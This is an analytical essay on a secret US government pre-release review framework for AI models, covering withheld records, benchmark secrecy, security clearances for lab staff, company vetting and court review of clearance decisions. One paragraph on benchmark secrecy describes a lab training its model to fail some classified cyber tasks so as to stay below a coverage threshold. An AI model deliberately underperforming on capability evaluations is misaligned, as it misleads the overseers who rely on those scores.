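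By mid-September the White House science office had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found almost everything blacked out except the names of two officials involved, as described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement.

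The refusal came in a letter of October 30 with an index of 30 records, 60 pages in all, every one withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes them:

- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority; and
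- 28 messages to AI labs, sent between June 25 and September 17, identifying trusted partners for a covered model.

The government claims the national security exemption for the framework and the 28 messages. That exemption applies only to information properly classified under an executive order, so the government is now treating at least part of the framework as classified. The official who spoke to Axios in August may have been careless, or the document may have been classified later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, if the agency's head or another designated senior official directs it.

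The letter's wording does not settle the matter, because its phrase "grave damage" does not match the test for any of the three classification levels.

If parts of the framework are classified, uncleared employees should not have seen them on August 4. Officials may have described only the unclassified parts, or some companies may have sent cleared staff. A company that joined would then follow rules that most of its managers could not read in full, possibly including the rule on which of its employees can use its model.

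The 28 messages about trusted partners are a stranger case, because officials sent them to the labs. The government's explanation is that the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. The imaginary lab owns its customer list and may publish it. If the lab submits 500 names and officials pick 30, the government has produced the selection and could try to classify it, much as highlighting 12 lines can make a copy of an ordinary log secret.

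The lab's sales staff would then know all 500 customers but might not be allowed to know which 30 the government had approved. This would be hard to manage because someone has to give those 30 the model. Most of the messages were emails. If those emails went to ordinary company accounts, either officials mishandled classified information or the names were not properly classified. The government could still withhold the names as confidential business information or under the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, neither of which requires the names to be classified.

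The dates suggest that officials were already choosing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. Protect Democracy's filing cites a June 26 news report that OpenAI had limited new models to trusted partners at the government's request. The report appeared one day after the first message in the index.

On November 6 Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, and the framework was still unpublished.

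### Reasons for keeping the test secret

Mitchell reports two defences of the secrecy: national security, and the fact that the framework is still changing. The second is weak, since agencies often publish rules and amend them later. National security is a much stronger reason to keep the benchmark secret than to keep the framework secret.

A realistic test of a model's cyber abilities might involve breaking into the software that controls a water-treatment plant. Publishing that task could show attackers a weakness that many plants share. Even a list of the topics tested might reveal which attacks the NSA thinks AI can now carry out.

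A developer that had the questions could also cheat by training its model on the answers, which would make the score meaningless. Here, the developer would mostly be tempted to lower its score. Suppose a model counts as covered when it solves 30 of 50 tasks, and the lab's model solves 33. The lab could avoid a month's delay by training the model to fail four of those 33, but a customer who worded one of those tasks differently would still get a working attack.

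Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts in Mitchell's article that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but sees none for hiding how the programme works. That distinction seems right, because knowing how long a review lasts or how a hospital becomes a trusted partner would not help anyone break into a water plant. An examination board can likewise keep its questions secret while publishing the subjects, the marking rules and the appeals procedure.

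Whether to keep the exact threshold secret is less clear. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to stop just below the threshold, but if the tasks stay secret, the developer can't measure how close it is anyway. Publishing "30 out of 50" would reveal little unless people also knew how hard the tasks were.

### A designation that a lab cannot check

Suppose the imaginary lab submits its new model and the NSA replies that it is covered. The lab's engineers are surprised, because the model did worse in their own tests than a competitor's model already on sale. In fact, the testers had left a working password in a file, and the model used it to solve five tasks it could not otherwise have solved.

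The engineers could rerun the tasks in a public benchmark and find the mistake, probably within a day, but they may not even learn the score on the classified one. Under the order, agencies are to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they could give cleared staff a full briefing, provide a short unclassified summary, or share nothing beyond the result.

The lab has few ways to contest the designation:

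- **Appeal within the framework.** The order requires no appeal procedure. The framework may contain one, but none of the press accounts mentions it.
- **Challenge the classification.** A cleared employee could argue that the results should not be secret. Winning would let the lab see them, but the appeals panel has no power to correct a score.
- **Sue.** Courts usually review an agency's decision only if it has legal consequences, and the government could reply that a voluntary designation has none. The lab's case would be better if officials later relied on the designation to restrict the model, though the evidence might still be classified.
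- **Ignore it.** Nothing in the order stops the lab from releasing the model anyway.

On paper, the last option is enough, because a mistaken designation does little harm if it has no legal effect. Critics doubt that companies feel free to use that option. A source told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which is usually sceptical of regulation, also calls it de facto licensing. These are judgements about how officials will behave, and the order's text suggests the opposite. But even a lab that trusts the text might accept a month's delay rather than test whether officials will follow it.

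The lab also has to explain the delay to customers, such as a hospital group that planned to install the model in March and now won't get it until May. Depending on the nondisclosure terms, the lab might be able to say that the government is reviewing the model, but not what the model did in the tests. The hospital group could conclude that the model is dangerous, or it could treat the review as a mark of quality. Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan they fear the second reaction, because customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

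The engineers have the most practical reason to want the results. If the model can disable a certain industrial controller, they should train it to refuse requests to do so before release. Suppose the NSA tells only the lab's cleared head of security, who cannot name the controller to the engineers. Even an instruction to block questions about one manufacturer's equipment would nearly reveal it. The lab could block questions about all industrial controllers, but that would annoy the factories that use the model for maintenance.

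The obvious solution is to get clearances for the engineers who do safety training. A lab that holds no classified information could thus join a voluntary review and, a year later, need clearances for some of the people who work on its main product. The lab would need them because it wanted to fix its own model, without any official having to demand it.

### Who gains from secret rules, and how to check them

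Secrecy affects companies unequally. Semafor reports industry concern that firms left out of the August briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Stan (2026) argues more broadly in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the rules.

Large developers could also learn about the threshold from the NSA's decisions on their earlier models. If the NSA says that version 3 of a model is not covered but version 4 is, the developer knows that the threshold lies between the two versions' abilities and can use its own tests to estimate where. The estimate might be quite good after six submissions, but a company that submits one model a year learns very little.

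*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations of the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants to put oversight in a civilian agency, where people can question it. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secret terms invite corruption, as well as mistakes that greater openness could prevent.

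The Federation of American Scientists has the most useful proposal for preventing mistakes without publishing the tasks. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government's standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

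Such an assessor might well have found the password in the file. But the centres work under Pentagon contracts, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. Using them would also take time, and the lab would still not know why its model was covered. It would help if a developer could request a second assessment by people who had not run the first, and receive a short unclassified statement of the reasons. A statement such as "The model completed several intrusions without human help" would reveal almost nothing to an attacker, and the lab could repeat it to the hospital.

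## What a security clearance requires of lab staff and their company

Suppose the imaginary lab's head of security, who has a clearance, knows which industrial controller the new model can disable. The engineer responsible for training the model to refuse dangerous requests needs a clearance before the head of security can share this. Getting one usually takes months, and both the engineer and the lab take on duties that last much longer than the work of fixing the model.

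### How one engineer gets a clearance

A lab requests a clearance for an engineer once it has decided that their work on a classified contract requires access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must request as few clearances as possible and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". This rule suits a shipyard with a fixed number of classified jobs, but it is awkward for an AI lab that expects to need many more cleared engineers without knowing when.

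The engineer fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign ties, debts, drug use and any criminal record. The lab's security officer checks that the form is complete, but may not share the answers with anyone else at the lab or use them for another purpose. Investigators then verify the answers by searching records automatically where they can and interviewing people if something needs explaining. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

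Adjudicators compare the results with 13 guidelines. These cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, preference for a foreign country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. Adjudicators also consider how serious and recent a problem was, so a problem under one guideline does not by itself decide the outcome.

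The guidelines on foreign ties probably cause AI researchers the most trouble. An American engineer might have parents in Shanghai, shares in a foreign start-up and an unpaid advisory post at a foreign university. All of this is legal, but a foreign government could threaten the parents, so officials can turn down an applicant who has done nothing wrong.

ClearanceJobs, a news site for people who hold clearances, gives the latest waiting times for company employees:

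| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Official figures for the whole executive branch are lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* puts the full process at 148 days for high-risk positions, which include those needing Top Secret access, and 85 days for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret. These figures cover government staff and contractors from January to March 2026 and exclude the slowest tenth of cases. Even so, they are about twice the targets of 75 and 40 days. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found errors and gaps in the 2024 statistics, so small changes from one quarter to the next may mean little.

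The clearance agency, DCSA, hopes AI will speed up investigations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who wants AI to make very small decisions and pass the results to a human. But even if the investigation took no time, a Top Secret applicant would still wait 146 days, more than half the current wait. Industry representatives at a March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee on industrial security policy, asked DCSA to explain why adjudication was taking longer.

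Officials can let the engineer see classified information sooner by granting temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, if they have found nothing adverse. The lab could then begin the repair within weeks. But officials can withdraw temporary eligibility without an appeal, so it would be unwise to make one temporarily cleared person responsible for the whole job.

### What the engineer must do afterwards

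Before seeing anything classified, the engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government, rather than with the lab, in front of a witness. The agreement lasts for life unless the government releases the engineer in writing. An engineer who joins a competitor two years later still cannot tell the new employer which controller was vulnerable.

The agreement also affects what the engineer can publish. Under the standard form, a person who is unsure whether information is classified must ask before disclosing it. Agreements for special intelligence compartments require people to submit related writing for review before publication. A classified contract can also require the lab to get approval before releasing even unclassified information about the work.

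The penalties for skipping a required review can be severe. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made Snepp give up his earnings from it.

An AI engineer is more likely to lose time than money. If the engineer writes a paper on a general method for making models refuse dangerous requests, and one example resembles the secret controller, a six-week review could make the engineer miss a conference deadline. Researchers who build their careers on publications may decide the clearance isn't worth it, much as Howard Morland refused one before publishing the hydrogen bomb article.

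The engineer must also report parts of their private life to the government. The Federal Register's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) extended common reporting duties, including those for foreign travel and foreign contacts, to all cleared contractor staff. DCSA's *The NISPOM Rule* also refers to approval before private foreign trips. *Everyone Needs to Report* (2021), a poster by the security company Adamo Security, also lists foreign bank accounts, foreign roommates, bankruptcy, arrests, media contacts, voting in a foreign election and adopting a child who is not a US citizen.

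Such a short list can make the duties sound broader than they are. The engineer has to report a journalist who asks for secrets, but not every journalist. Lunch with a Canadian colleague needs no report, but sharing a flat with that colleague probably does. This distinction matters at an AI lab, where cleared staff may work with foreign citizens every day.

Officials used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. DCSA stopped offering those reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting, which checks records automatically and alerts officials to possible problems. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026)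 reports that contractors have complained that they do not know how DCSA resolves alerts, and that DCSA is collecting more data.

The lab has to report on the engineer too. The eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* requires a company to tell officials about adverse information, but not rumours, about its cleared employees. This duty continues after an employee leaves. If the engineer decides to give up classified work, the lab must report that and the reason. A manager who learns that a cleared engineer has a gambling debt therefore cannot promise to keep it private. Some engineers will respond by telling their managers less, which harms both security and trust.

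### Engineers who are not US citizens

Foreign citizens can receive a limited authorisation instead of a clearance, but only if they have unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, no suitable American is readily available, and a senior official at the contracting agency approves.

The authorisation does not cover Top Secret information, Restricted Data, intelligence information or anything officials have not approved for release to the person's own country. Foreign citizens also cannot get temporary eligibility while they wait.

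These exclusions remove most of a limited authorisation's value for an AI lab, because the lab's most valuable classified material is probably intelligence about who is trying to break in and how. With a limited authorisation, a foreign engineer who designed part of the system that guards the weights might be able to study a Secret component that the government supplied, but not the intelligence report explaining why the lab needs it.

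Naturalised citizens can apply for clearances like other citizens, but many will have relatives abroad, and adjudicators will consider those ties. A lab therefore cannot predict from citizenship alone how many of its staff could get clearances.

### What the company must do

The lab also needs a facility clearance, which it cannot apply for itself, according to the eCFR. A government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor the lab, which must need classified information for a contract or another agreement. Since the agreement doesn't have to be a contract, a lab that receives help without selling anything might still qualify.

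The lab must also be an American company located in the United States, have a record of integrity, and pose no unacceptable risk to national security in the government's judgement. DCSA aims to complete its vetting of 90% of companies within 14 days of receiving their paperwork. Vincent (2026) reports in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* that the Pentagon's innovation unit plans a contract that would speed up clearances for start-ups. Both are plans, so a lab can't yet rely on either when setting its schedule.

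Three posts are compulsory under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*:

- The senior management official is accountable for running the facility and cannot pass that accountability to a subordinate.
- The facility security officer supervises the protection of classified information.
- The insider threat official runs a programme that gathers and reports signs that an employee may be a danger.

All three people need clearances at the same level as the company and, except in unusual cases, must be US citizens. One person can hold more than one post. If the lab processes classified information on its own computers, it must also appoint a cleared manager for those systems.

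DCSA reviews the lab's security regularly and can arrive unannounced. Reviewers may examine any area or container that the lab controls, though they should avoid unnecessary intrusion into employees' belongings. During an investigation, the lab must provide personnel files, security records and rooms for private interviews. The lab must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify to the government that the lab has corrected any problems.

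The lab must tell the FBI about possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activities at any of its sites. It must tell DCSA about suspicious approaches to cleared staff, lost classified information, new senior managers and changes of ownership. If an employee mishandles classified information, the lab must apply a graduated scale of discipline and report what it did. It can still decide how to punish an employee who breaks an ordinary company rule.

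Foreign investment gives officials more say in how the company operates. Suppose a foreign government's fund owns 12% of the lab and can name one director. DCSA might accept an agreement that also puts a cleared American from outside the company on the board. If officials are concerned about foreign loans or revenue rather than ownership, they can ask the lab to change the loans or reduce its foreign income. The lab must also tell them when it starts negotiating its own sale to a foreign buyer.

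These security rules give the reviewers no authority over a model's outputs or price. A lab with a dozen cleared staff and one locked room could probably comply without much disruption. But the compulsory posts and some of the ownership rules apply at the top of the company, even if very few people below ever see classified information.

### Decisions that managers cannot explain

The senior manager has to make decisions "based on classified threat reporting", according to eCFR, and most colleagues cannot read those reports.

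Suppose the senior manager learns from a report that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone at the company that maintains the lab's servers. The manager immediately ends the maintenance contract, at a cost of $30 million. Seven of the lab's nine directors have no clearance. When they ask why the lab paid so much to drop a reliable supplier, the manager can tell them only that it was a security matter.

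The directors can still dismiss the manager, but a permanent successor will also need a clearance. They could also ask for an unclassified summary, which might be enough if it explained that the supplier posed a serious risk. Or the lab could seek clearances for more directors, to form a small committee that tells the others whether the decision was reasonable. This would help, but the other directors would have to trust two or three colleagues on a $30 million question.

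Officials can allow a director to stay on the board without a clearance if the board formally excludes that person from classified information. The board's resolution must state that the director cannot adversely affect the company's policies or practices in its classified contracts. At the imaginary lab, the board could declare seven directors unable to influence part of the company's business. This is harmless if that part is a small consulting contract, but much more serious if the contract covers the system that guards the weights.

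Safety researchers may have even less opportunity to question a decision. Suppose one of them recommends delaying a model because it can carry out a certain cyberattack. A senior manager has read a classified assessment that the attack no longer works, and approves the release. The manager may well be right, but one who only wanted to meet a sales deadline could give the same explanation, and the researcher could not tell the difference. Giving a security clearance to at least one safety researcher who does not report to that manager would be a sensible precaution.

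Investors also can learn that changing suppliers cost $30 million but not what the lab gained from it, so a necessary expense looks like waste to them.

**Who can hold the key posts.** Officials can make it impractical for a lab to put certain people in key posts, though they do not choose its managers. If the chief executive is a foreign citizen, the lab will have trouble finding someone else with enough authority to serve as the senior management official. If its preferred security officer has a brother in a foreign army, adjudicators may deny that person a clearance. The lab can keep either person if it gives up its facility clearance, but giving it up becomes harder as more of the lab's work depends on classified information.

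The lab might put its classified work in a subsidiary with its own cleared managers. DCSA considers a parent company and its subsidiary separately and decides whether the parent needs a clearance. If it does not, the chief executive can keep running the parent without one. But the subsidiary's staff could not explain the classified basis for their advice to uncleared people at the parent, including the chief executive.

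The long wait for new clearances also favours former officials whose eligibility is still current. AI companies already hire such people for their expertise. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and that its board includes a former director of the National Security Agency. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. The companies chose these people, and nothing in the report suggests officials pressed them to. Still, a lab that needs a cleared security officer next month will have far fewer candidates than one that doesn't require a clearance.

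### If 40 of the 100 cannot get clearances

Suppose that 40 of the 100 people who can access the imaginary lab's weights cannot get clearances. Of these, 28 are foreign citizens, seven are Americans with foreign ties that adjudicators will not accept, and five refuse to sign a lifelong agreement. What happens to them depends on where the classified information is:

| Classified information | Who needs a clearance | Effect on the 40 |
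|---|---|---|
| Threat reports | A dozen security staff | Little or none |
| One component of the system that guards the weights | The 15 people who maintain it | About six need other work |
| The weights, or most of the system that guards them | All 100 | All 40 lose access |

In the last case, the lab would lose much more than 40% of its ability to work. If the 100 people worked in 20 teams of five, and the 40 who had to leave were spread among them at random, the lab could expect only one or two teams (about 7%) to lose no one. The other teams would have to replace people who knew why earlier training runs had failed.

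The other 60 could not carry on as before either, because they would need clearances before handling the newly classified material. A Top Secret clearance currently takes about eight months, unless officials grant temporary eligibility. The lab could not have cleared all 100 people years earlier because of the rule against building up a cache of cleared employees. It would have to persuade the agency to delay the change or phase it in.

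Careful engineering could prevent much of this. The government could supply the secret component as a sealed unit that cleared technicians maintain, so everyone else could use the system without learning how the unit works. But if the unit fails during a training run, the lab may have to wait for one of the few people allowed to open it.

Before accepting a classified component, the lab should therefore ask who will need access to it and whether an unclassified one would do. Once the component is in place, six engineers' jobs could depend on whether officials declassify one design document.

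### What clearances might prevent

The strongest reason for accepting these burdens is that spies and dishonest employees target AI companies. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accused of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. Some former employees were not surprised that a recorder was found. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

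The clearest example of theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about AI. Prosecutors said he had secretly worked with two technology companies in China while at Google.

Spies may also try to get hired. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which Constantin quotes, says people using false identities have sought jobs there and the company expects more to do so. The filing also warns that foreign governments could pressure employees after they join.

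A clearance would help most against false identities. Applicants have to provide fingerprints and original proof of citizenship, and investigators can consult government records that no employer can search. The reporting rules could help an employee who comes under foreign pressure, because they make it normal to ask for help early. Ding's alleged work in China is the kind of outside activity that cleared people must disclose. But Ding, as a Chinese citizen, would not have been eligible for an ordinary clearance, and the same rule would have excluded every other foreign engineer.

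Clearances also don't guarantee that staff will protect secrets. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied a vast number of National Security Agency documents. The Google theft involved copying files, which alarms and download limits might have stopped regardless of who the employee was. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers drew a similar lesson from the OpenAI case and called for tighter controls on employee access.

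Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposes little regulation for low-risk models but federal vetting, clearances and continuous security training for staff working on the most dangerous ones. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, argues that commercial companies cannot defend themselves against a determined foreign state.

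The argument that spies threaten AI labs is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that everyone with access to the weights needs a clearance. The benefit depends on how many spies federal vetting would catch that a company's own checks and technical controls would miss, and nobody has published a good estimate of that for AI labs. A lab without a working alarm on large downloads should probably fix that before it spends eight months clearing staff.

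### Vetting by the company

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that labs vet their own staff, with stricter checks for people who could do more harm. It cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites MacroPolo's tracker of AI talent, in which 38% of researchers who published at leading conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. According to the same tracker, 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions.

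These figures show how much American AI depends on people from abroad, but not how many could get clearances. Some of the 70% are Americans who studied overseas, and others have become citizens. Company-level figures are not public, so the imaginary lab's 40 out of 100 might be too high or too low for any real company.

Under the Just Security proposal, most staff at the imaginary lab would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people. Perhaps 300 people who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations would also answer questions about travel, business and personal ties to certain countries. The 100 with access to the model weights would face the strictest checks, including a detailed questionnaire, continuous monitoring and review under guidelines like those federal adjudicators use.

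| | Security clearance | Graded company vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Federal officials | The lab |
| Foreign citizens | Rare, limited exceptions | Eligible after individual checks |
| Records available | Government records, including secret ones | What the law lets employers collect |
| Classified information | Allowed, with need to know | Not allowed |
| After leaving the job | Secrecy for life | Whatever the employment contract provides |

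Company vetting would let many of the 40 keep their jobs. A foreign engineer who calls relatives in Beijing every week might lose the ability to copy raw weights but still run experiments through a restricted tool. Federal adjudicators could not offer that compromise, because they decide whether someone is eligible for classified information, not how a lab arranges its work.

The checks would be weaker, however, because employers cannot search intelligence files. California, where most leading labs have their headquarters, also limits some investigations. If an employer pays an outside firm for certain background reports, it must explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence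 assessment to its subject. Just Security suggests that Congress make a narrow exception for sensitive AI jobs.

Company vetting also cannot override export controls, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. Each licence application covers only one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. For some military technical data, American policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. The imaginary lab might have to keep its Chinese staff out of evaluations designed to produce weapons information, even if they passed its own checks.

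Even with these limits, graded vetting is the better way to protect weights that are not classified. The lab could use it for all 100 people and seek clearances only for the dozen who need to read secret reports. The 40 would then lose their jobs only if the lab found a problem, or if their work came to involve classified information.

The federal vetting help the White House offered in June could fill some of the gaps. Just Security suggests that agencies keep sensitive findings to themselves and give the lab only a recommendation about a person's access. This would avoid the difficulty with California law, but the lab would be relying on advice it could not examine. An agency might, for example, recommend against giving access to the engineer who leads safety testing, without saying why. The lab could legally ignore the advice, but if the engineer turned out to be a spy, its managers would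 have to explain why they ignored it.

Most managers would therefore follow the recommendation. Officials could then influence who holds a key post without granting or denying a clearance, and the engineer might have no formal way to respond. Under a better agreement, the agency would state how confident it is and which kind of access worries it, and the engineer could respond through someone with a clearance. The lab could then remove the engineer's access to the raw weights but keep them on the safety work.

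## Revoking clearances and what courts will review

An engineer at the imaginary lab might wait eight months for a Top Secret clearance and lose the use of it in a day. Officials can cut off access in several ways. Revoking the clearance gets the most attention, but it also requires the most procedure, because an employee who contests it can usually get a hearing. A company that loses its clearance, or the contract it depends on, has less protection.

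### Ways to cut off access

| Act | Who decides | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying or revoking a person's clearance | Federal adjudicators | Usually months | A hearing, then an appeal board |
| Suspending it | The responsible agency | Within a day if necessary | Usually none until officials propose revocation |
| Denying need to know | The official who controls the information | At once | None |
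| Invalidating a facility clearance | DCSA, for most companies | Quickly, if secrets seem at risk | Representations to DCSA, but no comparable hearing |
| Ending the contract | A federal contracting officer | On written notice | A claim for money |

**A person's clearance.** Officials deny a clearance to an applicant who does not qualify, and revoke one when its holder no longer qualifies. A suspension stops access while they look into a concern. The Department of Defense has long sent disputed cases about company employees to a separate review office, now called the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. Suppose adjudicators think the engineer hid a foreign bank account. The case would go roughly like this:

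1. The department sends the engineer a written statement of reasons.
2. The engineer answers each allegation under oath, normally within 20 days, and can ask for a hearing.
3. An administrative judge hears the case. The engineer can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses.
4. The judge issues a written decision. The losing side can appeal to a board, which looks for errors but takes no new evidence.

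The hearing is most useful when officials have made a factual mistake, such as confusing the engineer with someone of the same name. But the judge works for the Pentagon and must resolve doubts in favour of national security. The lab is not a party, so it cannot appeal if the engineer would rather take a job elsewhere than fight. The head of a department can also skip the hearing by personally deciding that holding it would damage national security.

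Officials can suspend a clearance without first holding a hearing. If they suspend the engineer's clearance in January and send the statement of reasons in June, the engineer spends five months away from classified work before receiving any allegations to respond to.

**Need to know.** Executive Order 12968, President Clinton's 1995 order on access to classified information, makes the decision that someone does not need access discretionary and conclusive. An official can take an engineer off the list of people who may read a certain report without revoking the engineer's clearance or making an accusation that the engineer could disprove. The loss is narrow because other officials can still show the engineer other reports.

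**The company's clearance.** DCSA might invalidate the lab's facility clearance if, for example, the lab failed to report a new foreign investor. Invalidation stops a company from receiving new classified material or bidding for new classified contracts until it fixes the problem. If the lab does not fix it, DCSA can revoke the clearance. The industrial security rules do not give the company a hearing like the engineer's, so its main remedy is to correct the fault and persuade DCSA that it has done so. Until then, its 12 cleared employees may be unable to start new classified work at the lab, even if their own records are spotless.

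A contracting officer can end most federal contracts for the government's convenience, without accusing the company of wrongdoing. The company can claim its costs and a reasonable profit on work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. It can take a dispute to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, but neither is likely to find the termination improper unless officials acted in bad faith or abused their discretion. The usual remedy is money rather than renewed access.

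Ending a contract can have the same effect as revoking clearances. If the contract was the lab's only reason to hold classified information, DCSA can close the facility clearance as unnecessary. The 12 employees then lose their access because their jobs no longer require it, and the Pentagon's rules on hearings exclude that situation. One contracting officer could therefore end all 12 people's access without anyone questioning their reliability. A classified agreement with another agency can preserve the lab's facility clearance.

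### Greene v. McElroy

Contractors' employees can get a hearing today largely because of *Greene v. McElroy*, the case of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who did not get a proper hearing. Greene was vice president and general manager of a company that made goods for the armed services. The government revoked his clearance over alleged Communist associations and sympathies. Chief Justice Warren wrote that the company discharged Greene solely because of the revocation, and that his whole field was then closed to him.

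In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene on a narrow ground. It held that the secretaries of the armed forces could not deprive him of his job without letting him confront and cross-examine witnesses, because neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised that procedure. Congress had continued to fund parts of the clearance programme, but the Court did not treat that funding as approval of the programme's procedures.

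The justices avoided deciding whether the Constitution guarantees cross-examination in such cases. Courts could still ask whether officials had authority for the procedure they used, and the president and Congress could still supply that authority. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which set up hearings for contractors' employees and included the exception for department heads. Because the hearings rest on an executive order, a later president could try to abolish them with another. A court might then have to answer the constitutional question that Warren avoided.

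### Department of the Navy v. Egan

Thomas Egan worked at a naval facility that serviced submarines. His job gave him access to classified information about when submarines arrived and left. According to a Department of Justice brief, the Navy denied him a clearance because he had convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, and had not disclosed two other gun convictions. The Navy also relied on his statements about past drinking problems. Egan had a chance to respond, but the Navy upheld the denial and he lost his job.

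Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the substance of the clearance decision. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the president, as commander in chief and head of the executive branch, the power to control access to secrets. It also reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might reveal secrets, and that an outside body without the relevant expertise cannot sensibly second-guess that prediction.

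The ruling still allowed the board to check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one and whether Egan had received the proper procedure. In its *Egan* brief, the government had agreed that a decision could be invalid if an agency had not given the employee the notice, reasons and chance to respond that its regulations guaranteed. *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), a later U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruling for a lawyer who lost a clearance, quotes that brief.

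*Egan* also left Congress free to provide for more review. It did not decide how courts should handle a constitutional claim, because Egan had brought only a statutory one.

Later in 1988 the Supreme Court decided *Webster v. Doe*, about a man the CIA had dismissed on security grounds. The Court let his constitutional claims proceed and warned that denying him any court to hear them would raise a serious constitutional question. Lower courts have since disagreed about how to reconcile the two cases.

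### Methods and judgements

In 1993, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears many cases against federal agencies, considered a challenge by four Defense Department employees and their unions to the department's security questions. The department was asking civilian employees who held clearances about arrests, debts, drug use and mental health treatment over their entire lives. The government argued that if courts could not review clearance decisions, they could not review how officials gathered information for those decisions either.

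Writing for the court in *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg*, Randolph (1993) rejected that argument. He gave the example of officials who search employees' homes at random, without warrants, to help decide who should have a clearance. Even if the president alone can make the final decision, a court can still stop the searches. The employees in *Greenberg* eventually lost on the merits, but they established that courts could hear their constitutional claims.

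*Greenberg* therefore leaves constitutional challenges to the government's methods open to review, but the court did not decide whether an individual can challenge the outcome. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the D.C. Circuit also allowed a narrow kind of discrimination claim, which an FBI employee could bring if colleagues had knowingly given false information to start a security review. A court can decide whether a colleague lied without deciding whether the employee deserves a clearance.

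### Lee v. Garland

In 2024, the same court gave the government its most useful precedent. Jason Lee, an American citizen of Chinese ancestry, joined the FBI in 2003 and held a Top Secret clearance. He failed polygraph examinations in 2013 and 2014, and the FBI revoked his clearance. He appealed within the Justice Department, and a review committee ordered a third examination in 2018. Before the examination began, Lee admitted that he had been a source for articles about what he considered improper polygraph practices at the FBI. He then refused to answer more questions about what he had told the media. The committee upheld the revocation, and the FBI fired him.

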